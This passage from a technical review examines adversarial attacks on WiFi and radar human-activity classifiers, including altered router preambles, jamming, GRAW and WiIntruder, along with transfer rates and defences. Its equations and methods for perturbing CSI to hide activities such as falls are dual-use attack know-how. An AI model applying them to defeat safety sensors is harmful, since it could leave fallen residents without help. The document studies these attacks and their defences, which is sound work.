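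An attacker who knows the model can also use a universal perturbation, so under equal conditions a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a universal one. The constrained white-box attack succeeded at most 5% of the time at 10 dB, while the constrained universal attack averaged 22.4%. The conditions differed slightly, because only the white-box attack had the statistical penalty, and it may have aimed for particular labels while the universal one accepted any wrong label. Even so, the white-box search probably missed perturbations that would have worked.

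Repeated smoothing may be one reason. Blurring a perturbation twice makes it smoother than blurring it once, whereas a true projection has no further effect when applied again. Since the attack repeats the operations after every step, parts of the perturbation added in early steps may be blurred up to 100 times, which does not happen to a signal in a real room. A low success rate in such a test can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and stronger searches would be needed to tell which.

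### Transfer to another model

The earlier version also tested whether perturbations transfer between models. Three of its models were large: a convolutional network, a recurrent network and ResNet-18, a deep image network adapted to CSI. The other three were tiny, with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters each, and classified a compressed version of the recording. These are the average success rates of untargeted, unconstrained attacks:

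| Source → target | 20 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny → another tiny model | 57.1% | 83.2% |
| Large → another large model | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| Tiny → large | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| Large → tiny | 2.5% | 16.0% |

At 40 dB, none of the averages was above about 4%. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge that the rates between tiny models were high because all three began with the same trained encoder, the part that compresses the recording. An attacker with such a surrogate already has a good part of the target model. For models that did not share an encoder, the success rate was 10 to 16% at 10 dB and almost zero at 20 dB.

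Even these rates may overstate a real attacker's success, because the source and target models were trained on the same dataset. A burglar would have to train a surrogate model on data from other people in another room, with other hardware. The rates are already far below the 80% that Yin and colleagues obtained with clustered signals. The two studies used different tasks, models and kinds of perturbation, so either could be closer to what a real attacker would achieve.

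### Model size, task and spread

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude from the latest version that simple architectures withstand attacks better than high-capacity sequence and vision models. "Simple" must refer to their layout, because the simple model that resisted best often had the most parameters. A single fully connected layer from 171,000 inputs to 256 units has 43.8 million weights, about four times as many as all of ResNet-18.

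In the earlier version, the tiny models were more vulnerable. White-box attacks on NTU-HAR, a set of six activities including falls, succeeded 42% of the time against them and 27% against the large models, averaged over all budgets and methods. If size means the number of parameters, both versions are compatible with larger models being harder to fool, although they sound contradictory. Neither establishes this, because the models differ in much more than size. Training one architecture at several widths would be a better test. Until then, a manufacturer shouldn't choose a simple network expecting it to be robust.

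The second conclusion, that activity recognition is highly susceptible to attack and identification is strongly resistant, is weaker still. In the latest version, the attacks on activity recognition were untargeted and those on identification were targeted. Targeted attacks are harder regardless of the task, as the experiments on wearables and skeletons also showed, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the task from that of the attack type.

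The earlier version allows a partial check because it applied both kinds of attack to both tasks. The identification dataset, NTU-HID, contains the gaits of 14 people.

| Goal of the attack | Activities (NTU-HAR) | Identification (NTU-HID) |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| A chosen wrong label | 47.6% | 33.8% |

The gap between identification and activity recognition was only 4 percentage points when any wrong label counted as success, but it grew to 14 when the attack had to produce a chosen label. Some of the increase probably comes from the number of classes, since a chosen label is one of 13 wrong ones in identification and one of five in activity recognition. Most of the "inherent" resistance of identification may therefore come from how the researchers set up the attack.

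Averages like these also hide large differences between settings. On UT-HAR, a dataset of seven activities, the earlier version reports an average white-box success rate of 62.3% at 10 dB, with a standard deviation of 46.0 percentage points. The highest standard deviation possible with that average is about 48.5 points, which occurs only if every rate is either 0 or 100%. So in most settings, the attack must have worked nearly always or nearly never. This is probably because the average combines unconstrained attacks, which mostly succeeded at this budget, with constrained ones, which mostly failed.

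The perturbation budget had a clearer effect. On the two activity datasets, average success was around 5% at 40 dB, where the perturbation is 1% of the signal's norm, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. At 20 dB, it was between 45 and 56%.

### Changing the features and changing the world

The gap between constrained and unconstrained attacks is an instance of a more general problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, the numbers a classifier reads, from the problem space, the real objects behind those numbers. Its main example is Android malware. An attacker who knows exactly which features would make a malicious app look harmless must still write a working app with those features.

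They identify four kinds of constraint on an attack in the problem space. In a home with WiFi sensing, these would roughly be:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can actually do, such as transmit a signal or move a reflector.
- **Preserved semantics:** what has to stay the same. The person must still fall, and the internet connection may have to keep working.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result would look genuine to someone who inspects it.
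- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives noise removal, phase correction and filtering.

Satisfying these constraints usually alters features that the attacker did not want to alter. If x is the original input and δ* the ideal perturbation, the classifier receives

x + δ* + η,

where η stands for the side effects. A transmitter meant to disturb ten subcarriers for a tenth of a second, for example, may also disturb their neighbours and reach each antenna differently. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt. Pierazzi and colleagues show that an attack which already has the highest possible confidence in the feature space can only keep or lose confidence when it moves to the problem space. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary could go either way. An attacker who expects side effects therefore has good reason to aim well past the boundary,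 which takes a larger perturbation.

They also prove that a successful attack in the feature space is necessary for one in the problem space, but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce every change that the feature-space constraints permit. Malware that can edit the CSI freely comes close to meeting this condition, but a neighbour with a transmitter does not.

The first half of that result implies that if no perturbation within the physical constraints fools the model, no physical attack will either, provided the constraints admit everything an attacker could physically produce. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume that their constraints act as a filter for problem-space attacks, but they did not check this by sending any of the perturbations through a room. The filter probably admits some perturbations that an attacker could not produce and excludes some that an attacker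 could.

The physical constraints still allow some perturbations that an outside attacker couldn't deliver. A perturbation can be smooth in time and properly correlated across frequencies and antennas but still depend on the exact recording it was computed for. To deliver it, the attacker would have to know the victim's movement in advance, start at the right packet and account for the path from their own transmitter to the receiver. The figures of 19 and 27% are therefore probably too high for an outside attacker.

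It also excludes perturbations that some attackers could produce easily. Suppose the attacker controls the sender and, on subcarrier k, transmits Xₖ(1 + eₖ) instead of the correct LTF value Xₖ. The receiver still divides what arrives by Xₖ, so, ignoring noise, it computes

Ĥₖ = HₖXₖ(1 + eₖ) / Xₖ = Hₖ(1 + eₖ),

where Hₖ is the true channel. The attacker can choose a different eₖ for each subcarrier and packet, so nothing forces the change to be smooth across frequency or time, although it does have the same relative effect at every receiving antenna. The constraints describe what walls and moving bodies do to a signal, and a dishonest sender isn't bound by them. Researchers have since altered packets in this way on real hardware.

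The malware experiments also give reason not to treat physical constraints as a defence in themselves. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones until the classifier labelled them harmless. The attack took a few minutes per app on average and worked even against a classifier designed to resist such attacks. Because they searched only among changes they knew they could make, they never had to turn an ideal set of features into an app. An attacker on a WiFi system could similarly search among the signals a particular transmitter can send, using the CSI each produces at a receiver.

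## Attacks on WiFi sensing through the air and their use to protect privacy

An attacker who can't edit the CSI directly can still change it by radio, because the receiver computes it from whatever signal arrives. An attacker who controls the transmitter, usually the router, can alter the packets it sends. Any other attacker has to add a second signal on top of the first, without knowing exactly when the next packet will come.

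### What an altered preamble does to the CSI

If a dishonest sender transmits x + b on one subcarrier instead of the known LTF symbol x, the receiver still divides by x, so its estimate of the true channel H becomes

Ĥ = H(x + b)/x = H(1 + b/x).

If the perturbation b is half of the signal x, the channel estimate is 50% too high in any room, because both take the same paths and walls and furniture affect them equally. The attacker needs to know the channel H only to produce a particular absolute change a, which requires b = ax/H.

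In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) checked this relationship with two software-defined radios, which process signals in software that the user can change. They multiplied the symbol on one subcarrier by factors between 0.5 and 3. The normal amplitude was 1.19, so the formula predicts 0.60 at the lowest factor and 3.58 at the highest. They measured 0.65 and 3.59.

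The alteration also affects the internet connection. A data symbol d later in the packet arrives as Hd, and the receiver divides it by the false estimate and gets d/(1 + b/x). With b at half of x, every data symbol shrinks to two thirds of its size. Slow WiFi modes tolerate this because they encode bits only in a symbol's phase, but faster modes also use its size. If the factor 1 + b/x were negative, it would flip the sign of the data. Li and colleagues therefore kept the factor between 0.5 and 3.

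A separate transmitter has a different effect. If it sends δ while the true sender transmits x, the receiver computes

Ĥ = H + H_E δ/x,

where H_E is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. This perturbation has its own echoes and depends on the attacker's own clock, so the attacker has to know or tolerate both.

### One symbol and several antennas

Most WiFi devices have more than one receiving antenna, and all of them hear the same altered symbol. The possible changes to their estimates are therefore

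(a₁, a₂, …) = (b/x) · (h₁, h₂, …),

with hᵣ as the channel to antenna r. The attacker can choose only the common factor b/x. A classifier's gradient will usually ask for something else, such as an increase at one antenna and a decrease at another.

GRAW, the system that Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues present in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, deals with this by projection. It picks the b whose effect comes closest to the desired change a:

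b = x (h · a)/‖h‖².

Suppose x = 1, the channels are h = (2, 1), and the desired change is a = (−0.4, +0.4). Then h · a = −0.4 and ‖h‖² = 5, so b = −0.08 and the estimates change by (−0.16, −0.08). The first antenna's estimate changes by 40% of the desired amount, and the second's moves in the wrong direction. If the sender has several antennas, each transmits its own LTF, so the attacker can choose a separate b for each.

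This example is deliberately unfavourable. Kim and colleagues compared the projection with a hypothetical attacker who could set the perturbation for each antenna pair separately. The projected attack needed at most 1.9 dB more power than this attacker to halve the classifier's accuracy, and about the same power to reduce it to chance. The most effective perturbations probably shifted the signals of the antenna pairs in the same direction anyway.

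The shared factor also gives the receiver a way out. In the ratio of two antennas' estimates, it cancels:

Ĥ₁/Ĥ₂ = H₁(1 + b/x) / (H₂(1 + b/x)) = H₁/H₂.

Some WiFi sensing systems already use such ratios, because the division also removes clock errors that the antennas share. An altered LTF should not affect these ratios, apart from noise. None of the models that Kim and colleagues attacked takes the ratios as input, so their results don't show how well GRAW would work against a system that does. A signal from a separate transmitter does not cancel in the division, because it reaches each antenna over a different path.

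### Interference from a separate transmitter

The crudest method is to stop packets from arriving. WiFi devices wait to transmit while the channel is busy, so a jammer can silence the sender by keeping the channel occupied. Every missing packet leaves a gap in the CSI. Jianwei Liu and colleagues used jamming against behaviour recognition in *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition* (2022). An attacker can create gaps without knowing anything about the classifier, but needs some knowledge of it to place them so that they produce a particular label.

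Kim and colleagues object that jamming also disrupts ordinary traffic. That disruption would give away an attack that lasts all day. But a fall takes under a second, and few people would notice an interruption that short. The harder problem for the attacker is knowing that a fall has begun.

ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for devices such as sensors and light bulbs, shares the 2.4 GHz band with WiFi. In *IS-WARS* (2021), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used ZigBee interference to attack activity recognition. A stray ZigBee signal seems ordinary in a modern home, but the interference is imprecise. A ZigBee channel is 2 MHz wide and covers only about six WiFi subcarriers. A single ZigBee symbol lasts 16 microseconds, twice as long as a standard LTF, so it is hard to keep the interference from reaching the data that follows. According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker also has to know the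 classifier, the form of its CSI input, the duration of the activity and the sampling rate.

In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove most of these requirements. Their attack, WiIntruder, uses a universal perturbation and one antenna, which can be anywhere in the room. The attacker computes the perturbation in advance on three fully known models. It targets internal features that respond to the person's activity, because other models may rely on similar features. The attacker learns H_E by starting to join the network and measuring the replies, since a radio path is the same in both directions.

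WiIntruder reduced accuracy on fifteen hand gestures by 79.6 percentage points to 9.2%, where guessing would give 6.7%. It reduced the accuracy of indoor localisation by 78.4 points, although the attacker designed it without a localisation model or data. The results were almost the same in a meeting room and an office. Cao and colleagues call the gesture task activity recognition, but it provides little evidence about larger movements such as falls.

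The perturbation was limited to the largest change in signal energy that the user's own movement caused, so it could be as strong as the real evidence of movement. Random perturbations contaminated the signal less in a preliminary comparison, which suggests that optimising the perturbation still mattered.

Timing is the weakest part of the argument. The attacker can't detect a packet and respond before its LTF has passed, so Cao and colleagues optimise the perturbation to work despite an unknown delay, which they represent as one random phase shift. But a delay of 50 nanoseconds makes the phase shift differ by a full cycle between the two edges of a 20 MHz channel, so a single shift would not describe the whole band. The attack still worked on real radios, perhaps because disrupting a classifier takes much less precision than forcing a chosen label.

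An attacker who doesn't know when the LTF will come also has to transmit much of the time, which interferes with the data. Cao and colleagues measured sensing accuracy but not packet loss. Li and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind corrupt the data and cause noticeable losses. Keeping the LTF secret would make it harder for an outsider to measure H_E, but as Cao and colleagues point out, new devices then couldn't join the network. It also wouldn't stop a malicious router, which has to know the LTF.

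### Altered packets from the router

Li and colleagues avoided a separate transmitter by putting the perturbation in the packet. They optimised a universal perturbation with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, using recordings of different activities and adding background noise from the room. The output is a set of factors that multiply the LTF symbols.

They tested it in an apartment, an office and on a balcony, with 35 volunteers and the two radios 2 metres apart. The attack success rate, the share of altered samples that received the attacker's chosen label, was 90.5% through the air and close to 100% when the team applied the perturbation to stored data.

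That is far above the 19% and 27% that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found for physically constrained attacks, even though they counted any wrong label as a success. The studies used different models and data, but one would expect this gap because a dishonest sender doesn't face those constraints.

The attacker in the main test knew the target model. Without that knowledge, success fell sharply:

| What differed between the attacker's model and the target | Chosen label produced |
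|---|---|
| The people in the training data | 66% |
| The layout of the convolutional network | 49% |
| The type of model: recurrent network | 27% |
| The type of model: transformer | 20% |

A model guessing at random among six activities would give the chosen label about 17% of the time, so the attack on the transformer barely worked. But when Li and colleagues computed the perturbation for a transformer, it succeeded 87% of the time, so the weak result was not because transformers are robust.

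Packet loss rose from 14.2 to 16.2%. The increase is small, but it is also easier to miss on a link that already loses one packet in seven. The size of the perturbation is harder to judge. Li and colleagues set a limit of 5% of the signal's magnitude, but their published algorithm applies it to each update. The final factors are limited only to the range from 0.5 to 3, so the total change could be much larger than 5%.

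They also propose that an attacker could enter the home through malicious router firmware, perhaps disguised as an update to an open-source system such as OpenWRT. Kim and colleagues write that ordinary WiFi chips don't let software change the LTF and that open-source router firmware does not expose that function, which suggests the attack would be much harder. Both teams used software-defined radios. An attacker with an ordinary router would have to modify the WiFi chip's own code, which neither team demonstrated.

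The two teams also differ on timing. Li and colleagues consider synchronisation unnecessary because the altered symbols are part of each packet. This aligns the perturbation with the packet, but if the perturbation varies over a window, it must also start when the classifier's window starts. Kim and colleagues list the window's length and sampling rate among the things Li's attacker must know. They raise the same objection to their own earlier attack, *Real-time Adversarial Attack to Deep Learning-based Wi-Fi Human Activity Recognition* (2025), which altered the LTF using a simpler gradient method.

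### GRAW and the problem of the unknown window

A gradient attack on a window needs the whole window, including CSI that the receiver hasn't measured yet. GRAW replaces the missing future with a learned guess. It works in four steps:

1. The designers train a surrogate model, a recurrent network, on labelled CSI recordings. For each complete recording, they compute a reference perturbation Â = α∇L, a step along the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
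2. A generator learns to imitate these references from the past alone. At each time step, it receives only the five most recent CSI arrays, about a tenth of a second of data, and outputs a perturbation.
3. In use, the router measures the channel from packets that the target device sends, and runs the generator every 20 milliseconds.
4. GRAW projects the result onto the LTF and scales it to the chosen strength.

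For the second step, GRAW uses generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network takes pairs of recent CSI and perturbation and learns to distinguish the references from the generator's attempts, while the generator learns to produce perturbations that the discriminator classifies as references. Behavioural cloning, a simpler alternative that trains a network to copy each reference directly, works less well in unfamiliar rooms. When the training recordings came from a setting with an obstructed path and the test had a clear one, GRAW reduced accuracy to the level of guessing at a PSR of −3 dB, while behavioural cloning needed 3 dB.

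Attacks that use the entire window put most of their power into a few critical moments, and they lose much of their effect if the classifier's window misses those moments. GRAW's generator has a short memory and can't predict which moments will matter, so it spreads its power fairly evenly. The attack therefore doesn't have to be aligned with the start of the window.

Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on data from five environments. One of the seven target models was a recurrent network like the surrogate, and they attacked it on all three datasets. The table lists the other six.

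| Dataset | Environments | People | Activities | Antennas (sender × receiver) | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, public | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 × 3 | Two recurrent networks, one with attention |
| JAR, public | 3 | 30 | 6 | 1 × 3 | Convolutional-recurrent network, random forest |
| RUAR, their own | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 × 2 | Convolutional network, transformer |

GRAW was the only remote attack in the comparison that reduced the accuracy of all seven models to chance. On TAR, it reduced accuracy by 80% with 11 dB less power than the next best remote method. Against models similar to the surrogate, it needed at most 1.9 dB more power than digital attacks to achieve the same effect.

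The paper calls this "zero-knowledge" operation. GRAW doesn't need to know the target's model, window or sampling rate, but it does need labelled recordings of the activities it is meant to hide. In most tests, these recordings came from the same dataset as the target's. The TAR and JAR results also come from calculating how an altered LTF would have changed stored CSI.

The hardware test is therefore the more important evidence. GRAW ran in real time on two software-defined radios and exceeded a 50% attack success rate at a PSR of −4 dB. At that ratio, 99.7% of 1,000-byte packets arrived intact, compared with 96.3% at −3 dB. The bit errors were concentrated in a few packets. If the errors at −4 dB had been spread evenly, they would have damaged about nine packets in ten. The attack success rate followed much the same trend as in the stored data and was higher at low power, so passing through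 real radios weakened the attack very little.

Two definitions change how impressive these figures sound. Kim and colleagues define the attack success rate as

(A₀ − A)/A₀,

where A₀ is the accuracy without the attack and A the accuracy with it. If a classifier starts at 90%, a success rate of 50% leaves it at 45%, still more than twice as good as guessing among five activities. Reducing it to guessing takes a rate of 78%, which GRAW reached on hardware at about −2 dB.

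The second is the PSR, which Kim and colleagues define as the average ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the LTF's. They don't give the formula for converting it to decibels. A PSR of −4 dB is a ratio of 10^(−4/20) = 0.63 if they used 20 log₁₀, the usual convention for amplitudes, or 10^(−4/10) = 0.40 if they used 10 log₁₀. Since the relative change in the CSI is b/x, the attack altered the estimated channel by an average of 63% or 40%, depending on the formula.

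GRAW's perturbation is large. If a subcarrier's amplitude averages 20 units and movement varies it by about 2, GRAW changes it by 8 to 13, several times the variation the classifier is supposed to read. GRAW clearly does better than other planned perturbations of the same strength, but Kim and colleagues did not compare it with random changes to the LTF, so it's hard to say how much of its success comes from imitating gradients and how much from its strength.

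The effect also varied widely between activities, which the average does not show. At −3 dB, one of the recurrent networks recognised almost no falls in the TAR recordings, while its accuracy on running dropped far less. In RUAR, the models labelled most altered recordings "turn". GRAW is an untargeted attack, so it was not designed to produce these particular errors. It pushed the input outside the range covered by the model's training data, and the model defaulted to one label.

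The routes through the air differ most in the access they need:

| Route | Access | Knowledge | Timing | Effect on WiFi traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed packet loss | A jammer in range | None to create gaps; some to choose the label | Must block the right packets | Interrupts it |
| ZigBee interference (Huang and colleagues) | A ZigBee transmitter in range | The classifier and its window | Must match the window | Overlaps some of the data |
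| Injected universal perturbation (Cao and colleagues) | A software-defined radio in range | Three other models and the attacker's own channel | Tolerates some delay | Not measured |
| Altered LTF (Li and colleagues) | Control of the sender's radio | The classifier, or a close surrogate | Must match the window if the perturbation varies | Packet loss up from 14.2 to 16.2% |
| GRAW (Kim and colleagues) | Control of the sender's radio | Labelled recordings and recent CSI | An update every 20 ms | 99.7% of packets intact at −4 dB |

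For the neighbour with one transmitter, only the first three rows are available. The attacks with the best evidence need the router.

### Perturbation as protection

A router's owner can alter its signals without breaking into it, and may want to do so to protect privacy. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) explains that because WiFi signals pass through walls, each WiFi device in a home can help someone outside track the people in it. Han and colleagues give the example of a thief who monitors the signals to find an empty house.

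There is a reasonable case for using GRAW against such sensing, because residents can't see a device that analyses their CSI and can't practically turn off their internet. *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also proposes modifying the known symbols to protect privacy.

However, GRAW is much better suited to protecting against a device on the home network, such as a smart speaker or television that secretly recognises activities, than against an outside receiver that only listens. GRAW measures the channel from packets that the spying device sends to the router, and a receiver that only listens sends none. That receiver would still pick up the altered LTF, but GRAW would have computed the perturbation for a different channel. The eavesdropper could also use signals from laptops, phones and other devices instead, which GRAW does not change.

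Besides using ratios between antennas, a determined spy could undo the alteration with a software-defined radio. The spy would decode the data in a packet, reconstruct what the sender transmitted and use that to estimate the channel again. This would work because the router alters only the LTF, so the data still reflect the true channel.

Reflecting surfaces avoid this problem because they change the channel itself. *IRShield* (Staat, Mulzer and colleagues, 2021) used a metasurface panel to obscure the effect of movement on the signal. The data and the LTF pass through the same altered channel, so comparing them reveals nothing. IRShield reduced the detection rate of a motion-detection attack using ordinary WiFi devices to 5% or less. This is a strong result for a defence because detecting movement is easier than recognising activities.

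*The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) tested an obfuscation scheme of this type against an attacker who also had a panel. Under certain conditions, the attacker's panel raised the detection rate from 45% to 86%. A defence that works against an attacker with ordinary equipment may therefore fail against a better equipped one, though the experiment doesn't show that all such defences do.

### The resident, the spy and the carer

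In GRAW's test, the classifier missed nearly all falls. That helps a resident who wants to hide from a spy, but it is about the worst possible result for a carer who relies on the same kind of sensor. The altered signal is the same whether or not the resident wants the classifier's owner to monitor them. A person who lives alone may want both protection from outsiders and help after a fall.

Defences against these attacks can help spies as well as legitimate users. Cao and colleagues retrained sensing models with perturbed samples as a separate class, and the models then detected more than 97% of WiIntruder's perturbations. A manufacturer could use this to warn a carer that someone is tampering with the signal, but a spy could use it to discard perturbed data and wait for clean data. Adversarial training would help both the manufacturer's and the spy's models keep recognising activities.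 Kim and colleagues tested GRAW against adversarial training, and it did better than the other two remote attacks. However, GRAW lost more of its effect than behavioural cloning did against a filter based on principal component analysis, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the data.

Switching the perturbation on only when needed could protect the resident without blocking the carer's monitoring. Kim and colleagues expect users to activate GRAW on demand, and recommend keeping its active time short because strong perturbations noticeably degrade the connection. This doesn't suit a resident who wants protection most of the day, and nobody can plan to switch it off before a fall so that the carer's system can detect it. The router also can't yet detect spying and turn on the perturbation in response, because the recognition runs inside the spy's device.

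Another way is to give the trusted sensor a physical advantage. PhyCloak (2016) receives the radio signal and simultaneously retransmits a distorted version, which obscures features such as Doppler shifts. Kim and colleagues say that it spares a legitimate sensor only if that sensor is placed with the relay, and that it needs dedicated hardware and works with single antennas. It was also designed to counter older sensing methods that measured physical features directly. *Interference-Negligible Privacy-Preserved Shield for RF sensing* describes Aegis, a system that separates authorised sensors from eavesdroppers by location. It is meant to stop eavesdroppers anywhere outside a protected area, on any WiFi band, while authorised sensing continues. It is therefore better suited to shielding a bedroom with a carer's sensor from eavesdroppers outside than from a hostile device on the same shelf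 as the sensor.

The formula for the altered LTF suggests a third option. A router that changes x to x + b knows b, and could send it in encrypted form to the carer's device, which would then recover the true channel:

Ĥ / (1 + b/x) = H.

The spy would receive the same packets without knowing b. The carer's advantage would come from a key rather than a more robust classifier, so better classifiers would not automatically help the spy. The router would have to choose values of b that the spy couldn't predict, and values that imitate a known gradient attack may be too predictable. It would also have to prevent the spy from recovering the channel from antenna ratios or the data. Other devices in the home would have to protect their own packets in the same way.

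## Attacks on radar recordings of human movement

A radar transmits its own chirps and measures their echoes, so there is no router whose packets an attacker could alter. An attacker outside the device has to add echoes or change existing ones. Nearly all published attacks on radar activity recognition instead edit recorded data, usually the images that software computes from the echoes.

### What a small change means

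Each cell of a range-Doppler frame holds the strength of the radar echoes at one distance and speed. The cells of a range-angle heat map do the same for distance and angle, and those of a micro-Doppler spectrogram for speed and time. The classifier reads a series of frames or heat maps, but only one spectrogram.

In these three formats, a small change makes some cells slightly brighter or darker. If the software stores brightness in decibels, equal changes in brightness can take very different amounts of power. If a cell is 40 dB below the strongest echo, brightening it by 3 dB takes a ten-thousandth of the power needed to brighten the strongest cell by 3 dB, but the two changes are equal under an ℓ∞ budget.

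To make a point cloud, radar software keeps only the echoes that are stronger than their surroundings by a certain margin, so a slight change to the signal has no effect unless it makes a point appear or vanish. Some classifiers count the points in small boxes called voxels. A digital attack can add 0.1 to such a count, but counts from a real scene are always whole numbers.

### Pictures that no echo could produce

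Each cell of a spectrogram starts out as a complex number with a size and a phase, and the software usually discards the phase. If the true signal in a cell is s and the attacker adds a weaker signal a, the new size is |s + a|, which can lie anywhere between |s| − |a| and |s| + |a|. To darken the cell, the attacker has to send a signal with roughly the opposite phase to s. At 77 GHz, the required phase reverses whenever the reflecting hand moves one millimetre towards the radar, because the path out and back shortens by half a wavelength. If the attacker doesn't know the phase, the added signal increases the cell's power on average, so brightening dark cells is much easier than darkening bright ones, a difference that a gradient attack on the spectrogram image ignores.

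The cells also depend on each other. Suppose a radar sends 1,000 chirps a second and the software follows one distance for four seconds. That gives 4,000 complex samples, or 8,000 real numbers. If the software applies a Fourier transform to windows of 128 chirps and moves the window by 16 chirps each time, the spectrogram has 243 × 128 = 31,104 cells. They are all computed from the same 8,000 numbers, so an attacker who changes each cell freely will almost always create a spectrogram that no signal could produce. This particular obstacle disappears if the windows don't overlap.

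A single reflector also alters many cells at once. It appears at its own distance and speed in every frame, spills into neighbouring cells, and moves across the grid as the person moves. If it stays still, the software may remove it along with the walls and furniture. Zhou, Yu and colleagues note in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* that this processing is so complex that attacks on the data are hard to carry out against a real radar.

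These constraints don't rule out physical attacks. As with WiFi, an attacker can restrict the search to changes they can physically produce, but the digital attacks on frames and heat maps were not restricted in this way.

### A Doppler sensor for hospital patients

*Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition* (Yang, Zhao and Yan, 2020) describes the earliest of these attacks, on a system that monitors patients with two Doppler sensors. A small convolutional network read windows of 256 samples and classified each as lying in bed, turning over in bed, walking in the room or "no vital signs". The attacker knew the model, counted any wrong label as a success, and directly edited the digitised sensor signal, which is still close to the physical one.

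Yang and colleagues report that the attack reduced accuracy by as much as 85%, but that figure is only for the "no vital signs" class under the basic iterative method. Average accuracy over the four classes fell from 92% to 42%. The table shows the losses alongside the attack's budget, which is expressed as a share of each signal's standard deviation.

| Class | Budget relative to the signal's variation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
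|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 36% | 97% | 11% |
| Walking in the room | 34% | 87% | 32% |
| Turning over in bed | 15% | 91% | 56% |
| Lying in bed | 4% | 93% | 69% |

Classes with larger relative budgets lost more accuracy. Yang and colleagues chose a separate budget for each class, so the differences in accuracy loss may reflect those budgets more than how easy each activity is to attack. A real attacker would also have to know the patient's activity to pick the right budget.

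The test set's 19,845 windows all come from 21 recordings. Each window shares 255 of its 256 samples with the next, so the windows are far from independent.

Yang and colleagues warn that an attack could make a patient without vital signs look like one who is lying in bed. However, their "no vital signs" recordings came from an empty room, so the experiment shows only that the attack can make an empty room look like an occupied bed. This is probably the easiest result to reproduce physically, because the attacker only has to add a weak signal and has no strong echo to cancel, but Yang and colleagues did not try it with a real signal.

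### Gestures and the frames around them

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on networks that recognise six hand gestures, such as swiping left or drumming. Nine people made 2,347 recordings, each fitted to 50 range-Doppler frames of 80 × 126 cells, or 504,000 values per recording. All the attacks were targeted, and the success rate is the share of 1,000 attempts in which the model gave the label the attacker chose. The attacker had one second to compute each perturbation, because the radar passes its frames to the classifier without delay.

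An attacker who knew the model succeeded every time with the basic iterative method. The largest change to any cell was typically about one grey level, in recordings that span roughly 130. The digital change is very small, but the corresponding change in radio power depends on how the software scaled the frames.

Two of the networks were purely convolutional, and one was about 12 times as large as the other. The table shows how well perturbations transferred between them when the attacker could alter any frame and when it could alter only padding, the filler frames that the software adds to short recordings.

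| What the attacker's model shared with the target | Any frame altered | Only padding altered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 74–84% |
| The architecture, but not the people in the training data | 35–79% | 51–68% |
| The training data, but not the architecture | 28–35% | 28–48% |
| Neither | 19–30% | 25–41% |

The networks labelled only 72 to 74% of unaltered test recordings correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the other five gestures, an unaltered recording would receive the attacker's chosen label 5 or 6% of the time. Every rate in the table is well above that.

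The time limit probably made the attacks less successful. Gradients take longer to compute for larger networks, so the attacker could take fewer steps. Ozbulak and colleagues say this is why perturbations from a third, recurrent network fooled a copy trained on other people only 13% of the time. A current graphics card could compute many more steps in a second, so the attack would probably transfer better today.

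The padding attack exploits the fixed input length of 50 frames. When a gesture is shorter, the software fills the gap with copies of a median frame, which contains no gesture, and the attack changes only these copies. At each step it adjusts the three padding frames changed least so far, to spread the perturbation out. The attack often transferred better than the ordinary attack, but its perturbations were also larger, and it hardly worked on long gestures that needed little or no padding.

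An attacker can't alter padding by radio, because the software creates it. A designer can also prevent the attack by adding the padding just before classification, where the attacker can't change it, or by making the network ignore it. The attack still shows that frames without any movement can determine the label. In a live system, those frames would contain real measurements, which an attacker might be able to influence by moving something just before or after the gesture.

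Ozbulak and colleagues write that an attacker can compute the padding once and reuse it. But their published formula optimises the padding for a particular recording, and the results come from 1,000 separate optimisations, so it is unclear how well a single padding pattern would work on new gestures.

They also examined which frames the attacks changed most. To measure a frame's importance, they replaced it with the median frame and recorded how much the score for the correct gesture changed. The Carlini–Wagner attack put most of its perturbation into the frames that were important by this measure. Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight the parts of an input that influence its decision, picked out much the same frames. The comparison with frame replacement is more convincing because frame replacement does not use gradients, whereas Grad-CAM and the attack both do, so some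 agreement between them is expected.

This suggests that an attacker limited to small changes has to make them during the gesture. The padding attack shows that changes at other times can also work, but they have to be larger.

### One perturbation for many movements

A universal perturbation removes the time pressure, because the attacker can prepare it before the person moves. *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) computes such perturbations for two models that track fitness exercises, one using heat maps and the other voxels. The attack repeatedly adjusts one shared pattern across a set of recordings until the model gives most of them the attacker's chosen label.

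In the black-box version, the attacker lacks both the model and enough recordings. The attacker therefore uses knowledge distillation to train a surrogate that reproduces the target's outputs, and a generative network to produce artificial recordings. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. Ozbulak and colleagues had already made targeted attacks on activity recognition, although Xie and colleagues describe earlier attacks as untargeted.

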